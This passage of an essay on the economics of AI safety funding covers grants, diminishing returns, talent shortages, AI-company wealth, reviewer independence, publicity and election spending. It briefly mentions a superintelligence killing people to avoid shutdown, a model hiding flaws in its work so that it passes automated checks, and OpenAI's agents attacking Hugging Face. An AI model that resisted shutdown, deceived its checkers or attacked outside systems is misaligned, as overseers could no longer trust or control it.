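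One explanation is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Another is that they find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Countries may also free-ride on one another's asteroid defences. And the cost per life may be low only because the US found a cheap way to save lives, not because it would have refused to pay more. Chevalier still accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend.

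### If the danger is negligible

Gans doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill people. In the scenario he considers, it would do so for fear of being shut down. But people find AI so valuable that they are unwilling even to slow its development, so a useful superintelligence would have little to fear. This argument covers only that scenario, and not an AI that causes harm by accident while pursuing another goal. Gans also thinks that people who use AI maliciously deserve more attention.

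Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe matters less than it seems. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that even using probabilities based on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes the payment would remove the danger completely. No research programme can promise that, so the 10% is closer to an upper limit on what safety is worth than to a recommended budget.

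The probability does affect whether today's spending is justified. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, eliminating it would be worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total, and a programme that cut it by a tenth would be worth $34 billion. A critic who puts the risk at 1 in a million would value the same programme at $340 million, less than a fifth of what donors and the two government institutes might provide in 2026 alone. That critic could reasonably say that research on extinction from AI already gets too much money.

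## Can AI safety research use much more money well?

Even if AI safety deserves billions of dollars a year, funders still have to find good ways to spend the money. Coefficient Giving expects its yearly commitments to reach about six times their 2024 level, and the founders and staff of AI companies have promised far larger sums. How much good that money would do depends on how fast returns diminish and whether the field has enough people, computing power and ideas to use it.

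### What a sixfold increase does to the next dollar

If progress grows with the logarithm of spending, the next dollar is worth k ÷ R, where k is a constant and R is what the field already spends. A budget six times as large therefore cuts the value of the next dollar to a sixth. Suppose a field spends $168 million a year and its next dollar would bring $12 of benefits. At about $1 billion a year, the next dollar would bring only $2. That is still a good investment, and the extra $840 million would have brought benefits of $3.6 billion, or about $4.30 per dollar. The field would remain underfunded until it spent about $2 billion a year, when the next dollar would bring $1 of benefits.

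R should cover the whole field, so one donor's growth is a poor guide. In the 2026 digest of funders, private giving rises from about $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026. Under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar would then be worth about 30% of what it was a year earlier.

The rule fails when a project has large fixed costs. If a secure computing system costs $50 million, the first $49 million achieves nothing without the last million. Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that started in 2026, expects costs like this. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who can't keep them secure. One large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects.

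The rule also treats k as fixed, although better tools can raise it. If new tools doubled k while spending rose sixfold, the next dollar would be worth a third of its old value instead of a sixth. The next dollar is also worth more when safety progress matters more. If more capable models made safety progress six times as valuable, the next dollar would be worth as much as it was before the sixfold rise in spending, even without new tools.

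Returns can also diminish more slowly when donors pay for several approaches and need only one to succeed. Resolution describes its own research as a set of bets like this. Suppose every approach costs the same and has an independent 5% chance of working:

| Approaches funded | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last approach | Added by the last approach under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
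| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.9 points | 0.25 points |

The twentieth approach adds more than seven times as much as the logarithmic rule predicts. But real approaches aren't independent. If all twenty rest on the same mistaken idea of how neural networks learn, they will fail together. They could also help one another. For example, some researchers want AI systems to debate in front of a judge, hoping that honesty is the winning strategy. Debate is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, and Resolution hopes that research on how networks learn can show whether it will.

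### Why people are harder to find than money

Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Its commitments are rising by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that increase would pay for about 1,300 more researchers for a year, but the field had only about 600 technical staff in the 2025 count.

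The need to train newcomers limits how quickly the field can grow. Suppose 200 of the 600 have enough experience to supervise others, and each can take on one newcomer a year. The field could then add 200 people a year, at a cost of $100 million. The rest of the $650 million would have to go to higher pay, more computing or later years.

Higher pay can attract people from AI companies, but it is an expensive way to expand. An organisation that raises everyone's pay to attract a few more people also pays its existing staff more. Raising the pay of 600 researchers from $300,000 to $450,000 would cost $90 million a year. If the raise brought in 60 more researchers, their salaries would cost another $27 million, so each extra researcher would cost $1.95 million a year. The raise would be better value if it also stopped people from leaving.

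Experienced leaders are especially scarce. Resolution says the shortage of researchers who could help found new organisations is one of the obstacles to spending more money, and admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. That makes sense for an organisation trying to move quickly, but somebody has to train the next leaders, and a donor who funds only fast-growing laboratories could leave the field short of leaders in a few years.

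Grantmakers are another bottleneck. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and most of its grants now need approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

Coefficient Giving has also made larger grants. If a grant of any size takes one person a month to investigate, that person can give away $120 million a year in $10 million grants, or $1.2 billion in $100 million grants. A shortage of staff therefore favours large organisations with familiar leaders, even when a small project would do more good per dollar. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. This suggests that another donor with time to investigate could still find good projects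 that nobody else would fund, though Coefficient Giving's own account of the proposals it rejects is not independent evidence of their quality.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, an organization about a month old. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution wants better reasons to trust an AI when nobody can safely test it. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, and its founding team comes from the institute's alignment group and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

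Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. This protects the funder if Resolution can't grow fast enough. But an organisation can hire 80 good people and still make no progress on alignment, so the conditions test Resolution's ability to grow more than its research.

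With an average staff of 60, $160 million would last three years at about $890,000 per person per year. The same sum could instead fund outside projects, as UK AISI's Alignment Project does. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 awards when its total stood at £27 million. If all of that money went to those projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000, and $160 million would pay for about 265 projects of that size.

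Small grants would fund more ideas and reach people who don't know the largest donor. Resolution responds that its research areas need to influence one another. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months have six chances to learn from one another, while colleagues in the same building can do so every day. Resolution also says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models, so more small groups might not be enough. It plans to pass some of its grant on to other researchers.

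The value of the grant depends partly on what Resolution's staff would otherwise have done. Irving's colleagues were already working on alignment at the institute and Timaeus, so moving them adds nobody to the field. Berger told Semafor that philanthropists should build up expertise partly because government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But a large grant to a nonprofit can also draw people away from such an institute, as this one did. The field gains only if the people who moved achieve more at Resolution, or if the institute replaces them with people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

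Success will be hard to judge, because Resolution wants either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is difficult. A convincing negative result could be very valuable, because it might persuade companies to stop before they build something they can't control. But a funder needs to know whether Resolution has found an important obstacle or has only failed to make progress. Outside experts could agree with Resolution in advance on what would count as each, much as a donor could have agreed on milestones with Goertzel.

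### Can computing do the work of researchers?

If money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, it might buy AI systems that do part of their work. Resolution plans to spend heavily on this. Its founders point out that AI agents have become much better at writing code since late 2025, which makes it possible to automate experiments. They also point out that AI has helped disprove a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

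The conjecture was a clearly stated problem, though, and alignment researchers often have to work out which problem to solve. Resolution's founders say current models are much worse than the best people at choosing useful definitions and experiments. They are also not confident that automation will work in time, because models can make mistakes that are very hard to notice.

The need to check results is therefore likely to limit how far computing can replace people. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 research results, of which 50 represent real progress, and the staff have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will find about five good ones. Doubling the computing gives them 2,000 results with 100 good ones, but they will still find only about five.

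A way to screen the results would help far more. If an automatic test rejected 90% of the bad results and kept 80% of the good ones, it would leave 95 bad and 40 good. By checking 100 of those 135, the staff would find about 30 good results, six times as many as before. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about 10 bad and 32 good, few enough to check them all. Resolution wants to combine theory with experiments partly because each can expose errors that the other misses. But the tests would have to catch the mistakes that matter, and a model that deliberately hid flaws in its work, for example, might learn to pass both tests.

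AI companies can automate their research too, and they have more computing power and earlier access to the best models than safety groups do. Automation may even speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because capability is usually easier to measure than safety. If automation doubles the speed of safety research but triples the speed of capabilities research, safety falls further behind. Safety groups still have reason to use automation, since they would fall behind faster without it.

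### How much AI company wealth could reach safety research

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and the shares started trading on 19 November 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). OpenAI has not gone public. Sam Altman thought it was a bad time to do so, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026).

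Shares in the two companies could provide enormous sums for charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives share counts and estimates from which one can value the Anthropic commitments at the closing price on 23 November, $87.64:

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has moved 5% of its shares into the fund but has set no timetable for giving |
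| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | $130 billion in late 2025 | The foundation already owns the shares, which aren't publicly traded |

The founders' pledge is the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes it as an expression of intent with no legal force, and the founders haven't settled when to give or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. They could donate shares without losing much influence. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a structure in which a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast a controlling 50.1% of shareholder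 votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

The Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund and set it up as a company. The New Indian Express notes that a US charitable foundation must give away a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns. This fund doesn't have to do either. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board may, at its discretion, add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value.

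Anthropic has not said what share of the fund, if any, will pay for AI safety. It has suggested helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, perhaps with direct payments. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company's safety and interpretability research will stay in-house. The OpenAI Foundation funds work on AI risks, but the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes in 2026 is less than 1% of what its stake was worth a year earlier. A new foundation has difficulty giving faster because it has to hire grantmakers from the same small group of experts as everyone else. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on disease.

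Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of it a year and 5% of that went to safety, the field would get about $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than private donors might give it in 2026. If they gave away 3% a year and 1% of that went to safety, it would get about $110 million a year.

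The amount also changes with the share price. Canelakes reports that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion soon after trading began and $144 billion two trading days later. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what private donors might give to AI safety in 2026. Berger told Semafor that his organisation has "basically no idea" how much it will receive from Anthropic's staff.

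Even so, the prospect of this money affects what donors should do now. If private giving to safety rises from $1.8 billion this year to $3.7 billion next year, then under the logarithmic rule a dollar given this year is worth about twice as much as one given next year. Some effective altruists have made this argument for giving early, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient Giving is also trying to build up organisations that could use the new money. If the money never arrives, organisations that hired in expectation of it may have to dismiss people. A donor could limit that risk by paying for training and shared equipment, which stay useful in a smaller field.

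### Who will judge the companies freely?

Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies could become major funders of the people who examine those companies. At the price used above, Anthropic's fund, the employees' pledges and match, and the founders' pledge add up to about $260 billion. If a researcher found a serious flaw in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the share price fell by 1%, those commitments would fall in value by $2.6 billion. Even if the donors never asked anyone to soften a report, a researcher hoping for their support would have a reason to choose a subject less awkward for them.

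Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to suit the available money. This could affect which ideas get support and which findings get published. Donors from AI companies may prefer tests and technical fixes over campaigns for a halt, because tests and fixes let a company keep building. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't prove the motive, since a funder could simply think a pause is a bad idea. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, points out that many people who monitor Anthropic share its employees' outlook, so they may miss the same problems even without pressure.

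Berger rejects the idea that his organisation, Coefficient Giving, is the "Anthropic Foundation". He argues that philanthropy has to pay for independent expertise because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

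The case shows that philanthropy can pay for an investigation that a government might have taken much longer to organise. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI wealth, because most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from a Facebook fortune. A harder test would be an investigation of Anthropic by a group that depends on Anthropic shareholders for funding.

Some organisations try to avoid that position. METR told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares may still depend on donors who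 own some.

Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give, so that a critical report no longer costs them money. They can also promise several years of support at once, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome finding. They can let someone else choose the recipients, although that helps little if every donor uses the same adviser. None of these steps would stop funding from shrinking in a market crash. The Next Web argues that a fall in AI shares would reduce the budget for examining AI companies just when outsiders had more reason to examine them. Government grants and donors with other sources of wealth would make the field's funding steadier.

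Companies' direct gifts raise the same concern. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. That pooled fund gives some protection because a government institute leads it and other backers contribute. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it finds alignment is harder than they think. It has only one funder so far, though it hopes to find more.

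### When safety research makes AI more capable

More money could do harm if it paid for research that brought dangerous AI closer. People usually make this objection about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique at OpenAI, defended his work in a 2023 essay, arguing that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as how to train an AI on tasks that people can't judge reliably. He thought the effect on capabilities was small, because companies could have got similar results in other ways and would have adopted RLHF before long anyway. He also argued that holding it back might have hidden how capable the models already were, leading to more sudden progress later.

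Critics replied that RLHF had helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, whose success drew huge investment into AI. Much of this dispute is about how much of that would have happened without Christiano's work. If companies would have developed the technique six months later anyway, his work is responsible for at most six months of the investment that followed. That could still be a large effect, and whether it was worth it depends on how much the early start helped alignment researchers. Christiano didn't claim that all RLHF research improves safety.

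Safety research as a whole probably has only a small direct effect on how soon AGI arrives. Suppose donors and government institutes spend $1.9 billion a year on safety, and companies spend $72.5 billion (the hypothetical figure used earlier) on making AI more capable. If each safety dollar advanced capabilities half as much as a company's dollar, safety research would speed up AGI by about 1.3%, or 24 days in five years. But a rare discovery could have a much larger effect than average if it changes what companies can sell, as the critics believe RLHF did.

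*Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, found that some safety tests mostly measure general capability. It recommends safety goals that researchers can measure separately from capability, which could help funders choose projects. If scores on a safety test rise whenever a company trains a larger model, the company will probably improve them without a grant. Funding that work would therefore add little, and it would carry a higher risk of speeding up AGI. But a technique that improves both safety and capability might still be worth funding if companies would otherwise deploy less safe models.

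Automated alignment research makes the problem harder. Resolution wants to collect examples of experts' judgment so that models can learn which research questions are worth pursuing. A model that learned this could be very useful for alignment, but an AI company could use the same skill to design a more capable successor. Resolution plans to publish most of its work quickly after checking whether others could misuse it, and hopes to share its research tools with similar organisations. It could widely share a method for detecting deception but keep its data on research judgment private. Withholding the data would make the grant less useful to other safety groups, but also to companies racing to build AGI.

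## What does publicity for AGI and its risks achieve?

Safety research is short of experienced people, and publicity may attract some whom higher pay would not. It can also persuade donors, give politicians a reason to act, and make concern about AGI's risks respectable enough to discuss at work. But publicity for AGI is hard to separate from warnings about it, because both spread the idea that AGI may arrive soon. A campaign, like a grant, deserves credit only for what would not have happened without it.

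### How public attention has changed

Opinion data that allow comparisons over many years are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but a few pollsters have repeated the same question. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Gallup has asked whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has returned to the subject since.

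| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% in December 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about human extinction (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 |

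The biggest change is the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between December 2022 and August 2023. Two famous open letters about AI risk appeared in those eight months, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, so the poll can't show which of these made people more concerned. The figure has hardly moved since, despite several more years of warnings. According to Pew Research Center (2026), concern among adults under 30 is still rising.

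Concern about extinction fell after the letters. It was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and MarketingProfs reports the low of 36% a year later. The first figure may have been a little high because the preceding question, about pausing AI development, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". However, YouGov soon repeated the question with some changes and got about the same result. If the letters frightened people, the effect seems to have worn off within two years.

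Small differences in wording matter much more than these changes over time. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Three months earlier, a poll of registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that only 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and they made up a quarter of all voters. A politician could be badly mistaken to read the 73% as a demand for action.

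Search data point the same way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters of 2023 and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those reports increased searches for that phrase more than two years of expert statements had. These counts depend on the exact phrase, though, and a worried person might well type something else.

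### Who signed the open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major laboratory paused. The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Only a few hundred people signed at first, but they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

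In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* the day after it appeared, and a few days later Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

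The number of signatures is a poor measure of support, because signing takes a minute and nobody counts the people who declined. The signatures of 1,324 employees are more informative than those of 100,000 members of the public, since the employees know the technology and risked annoying their employers. But that risk was small. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI itself said it hoped to contribute to the same work. The four letters also can't show a trend, because each made a different request, and the one from July 2026 didn't ask anybody to slow down yet.

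### What happens when people read a warning

Unlike polls, experiments can randomly assign who sees a warning about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

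In one study, reading five headlines in a row about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So publicity can change minds, but the change here was slight. Participants answered right after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Whatever they had read, they rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

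Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The researchers, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, suggest three reasons why existential risk did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public, but argue that many viewers could still remember bombed cities.

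One recommended strategy is to campaign on jobs and mental health to build support for rules that would also reduce larger risks. That could work for legislation, but it is a less promising way to increase funding for safety research. A parent who is alarmed about chatbots has no particular reason to want more spending on interpretability, so even a completely successful campaign might leave research budgets unchanged.

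### Researchers, donors and governments

But a campaign can be useful without changing the average citizen's mind. If 10,000 people read a warning and one of them becomes a good alignment researcher, a poll will not detect it.

Recruits' accounts suggest that publicity does draw people into AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings moved them and others in the AI safety community to act, and they think such people are unusual in being able to face the subject. But these accounts leave out everyone who heard the same warnings and did nothing, and recruits can't know whether they would have found the field anyway. Safety papers at the leading AI conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after the letters, but language models had also just given researchers something new to study.

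The warnings also haven't made extinction the main worry of most AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of those surveyed named existential risk as what worried them most. The others may still take it seriously, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe could worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

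Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute is one of the clearest cases of funding following publicity. In 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the institute held a conference on AI safety and published an open letter calling for research, and Musk announced his gift within days. No AI accident had prompted the gift, which was almost six times CEA's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2014.

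Britain's funding is a less certain example. The government announced the £100 million for its AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the letter asking for a pause but before the statement on extinction, so the statement can't have caused the funding. At first the government described the taskforce largely as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI. It began to emphasise extreme risks over the following months, so the warnings may have changed the purpose of the money more than the amount.

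The statement changed how politicians talked. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI was soon a topic in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in Parliament in September 2023. A year earlier, a minister who raised the subject might have sounded eccentric. This new respectability may be the most valuable thing the letters produced, but it is also the hardest to quantify.

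By 2026, incidents were prompting much of the action on AI risk. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman had long argued for rapid development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause training. Britain's extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute also followed security incidents.

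Campaigners could say that earlier publicity prepared people to take these events seriously, and that without it the Hugging Face attack might have passed as an ordinary security failure. This is plausible. If it is true, governments that already had officials working on AI risk should have responded faster and with better-designed measures than governments that didn't, but nobody seems to have made that comparison yet.

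### Did warnings about AGI help to start the race?

Some of the people most impressed by the warnings decided to build AGI themselves. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but good evidence supports much of what he said.

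DeepMind found its first major backer through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The trip gave them access to Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and one of the institute's main donors, whose firm invested roughly $2 million. The Summit conveyed enthusiasm as well as warnings, since many of its speakers thought superintelligence would be wonderful. Legg, who had worked at Goertzel's company Webmind, took both the promise and the danger seriously.

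In 2010, an AGI company like DeepMind would probably have found it hard to replace a donor who already believed in superintelligence. Its founders already wanted to build AGI, and Hassabis had run a video game company and published well-known neuroscience research, which might have helped them raise the money elsewhere. But Goertzel was looking for a few million dollars at about the same time, and the rich people he approached were interested but unwilling to pay.

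Safety worries were even more important to OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as its chairs. Yudkowsky regarded the launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. The belief that careful people should build AGI first, because it is coming and is dangerous, has helped to start at least two companies.

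It is much less clear that AGI is closer as a result. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, before it bought DeepMind. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began competing for the researchers who could build more of them. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they had developed to improve translation. Given this commercial interest, somebody would very probably have trained large language models anyway. But Google was slow to release a public chatbot until ChatGPT forced it to compete, so without OpenAI the investment boom might have come later.

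The warnings are responsible only for how much sooner they made that boom happen. They also helped create the field of safety research, and no one can estimate well whether they sped up the boom or the research more. The companies' founders also brought in safety teams that a rival with other motives might not have had, although OpenAI later disbanded its best-known safety team.

A campaign can at least consider its audience. Voters who hear that AGI is coming and might be dangerous can do little to speed it up, but an ambitious founder or an investor can, and in these cases did. Now that most large technology companies are already competing to build AGI, the same warning would speed up development less, for much the same reason that promotion adds little to AGI development that investors already fund.

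### Opposition and election spending

Publicity can also create opponents. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would suit it. He also complained that year of a "doomer" campaign paid for by a few wealthy donors. Weiss-Blatt has mapped this network's funding. Most of the money for AI safety groups does come from a few donors. That is a reason to look for shared assumptions among the groups, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong, and AI companies have also paid for lobbying.

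Two months earlier, technology investors and executives had set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give to candidates directly). It prefers light federal regulation to state laws, which Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* calls a patchwork. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 from donors such as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

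NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 elections, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided. The difference in success rates is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

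The clearest contest between Public First and Leading the Future was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, but he lost to an opponent even though Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Winning also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and safety advocates became more active. The group also couldn't rely on the candidates it helped. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders opposed.

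Public opinion may have mattered more than either side's money. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the anger at AI was about data centres, jobs and the influence of rich men. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won by campaigning on unease about data centres. A member of Congress elected that way has a mandate to restrain technology companies, but not necessarily to fund alignment research.

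Concern about AI is also becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. Safety campaigns may have contributed, but so may dislike of a president who supports fast AI development and of the executives who support him.

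A partisan split would hurt safety research, because funding for a government institute has to survive changes of government. So far the split is incomplete. Both super PACs supported candidates from both parties, and the House committee vote to double CAISI's budget was unanimous. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. It also notes that Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, had both called for federal action.

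Doubling CAISI's budget would add $10 million a year, and Public First's campaign cost more than six times that. The campaign would be very poor value as a way to fund research, but Public First mainly wanted regulation, which could be worth far more if it changed how companies behave. Regulation is harder to pass than to block, because a bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, while its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages.

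### Is talk of extinction a form of advertising?

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which could impress investors. It can then present itself as the responsible builder and ask for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In a 2023 article in *Scientific American*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged people to focus on the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Officials worried about a future superintelligence may overlook the people whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan or a job today.

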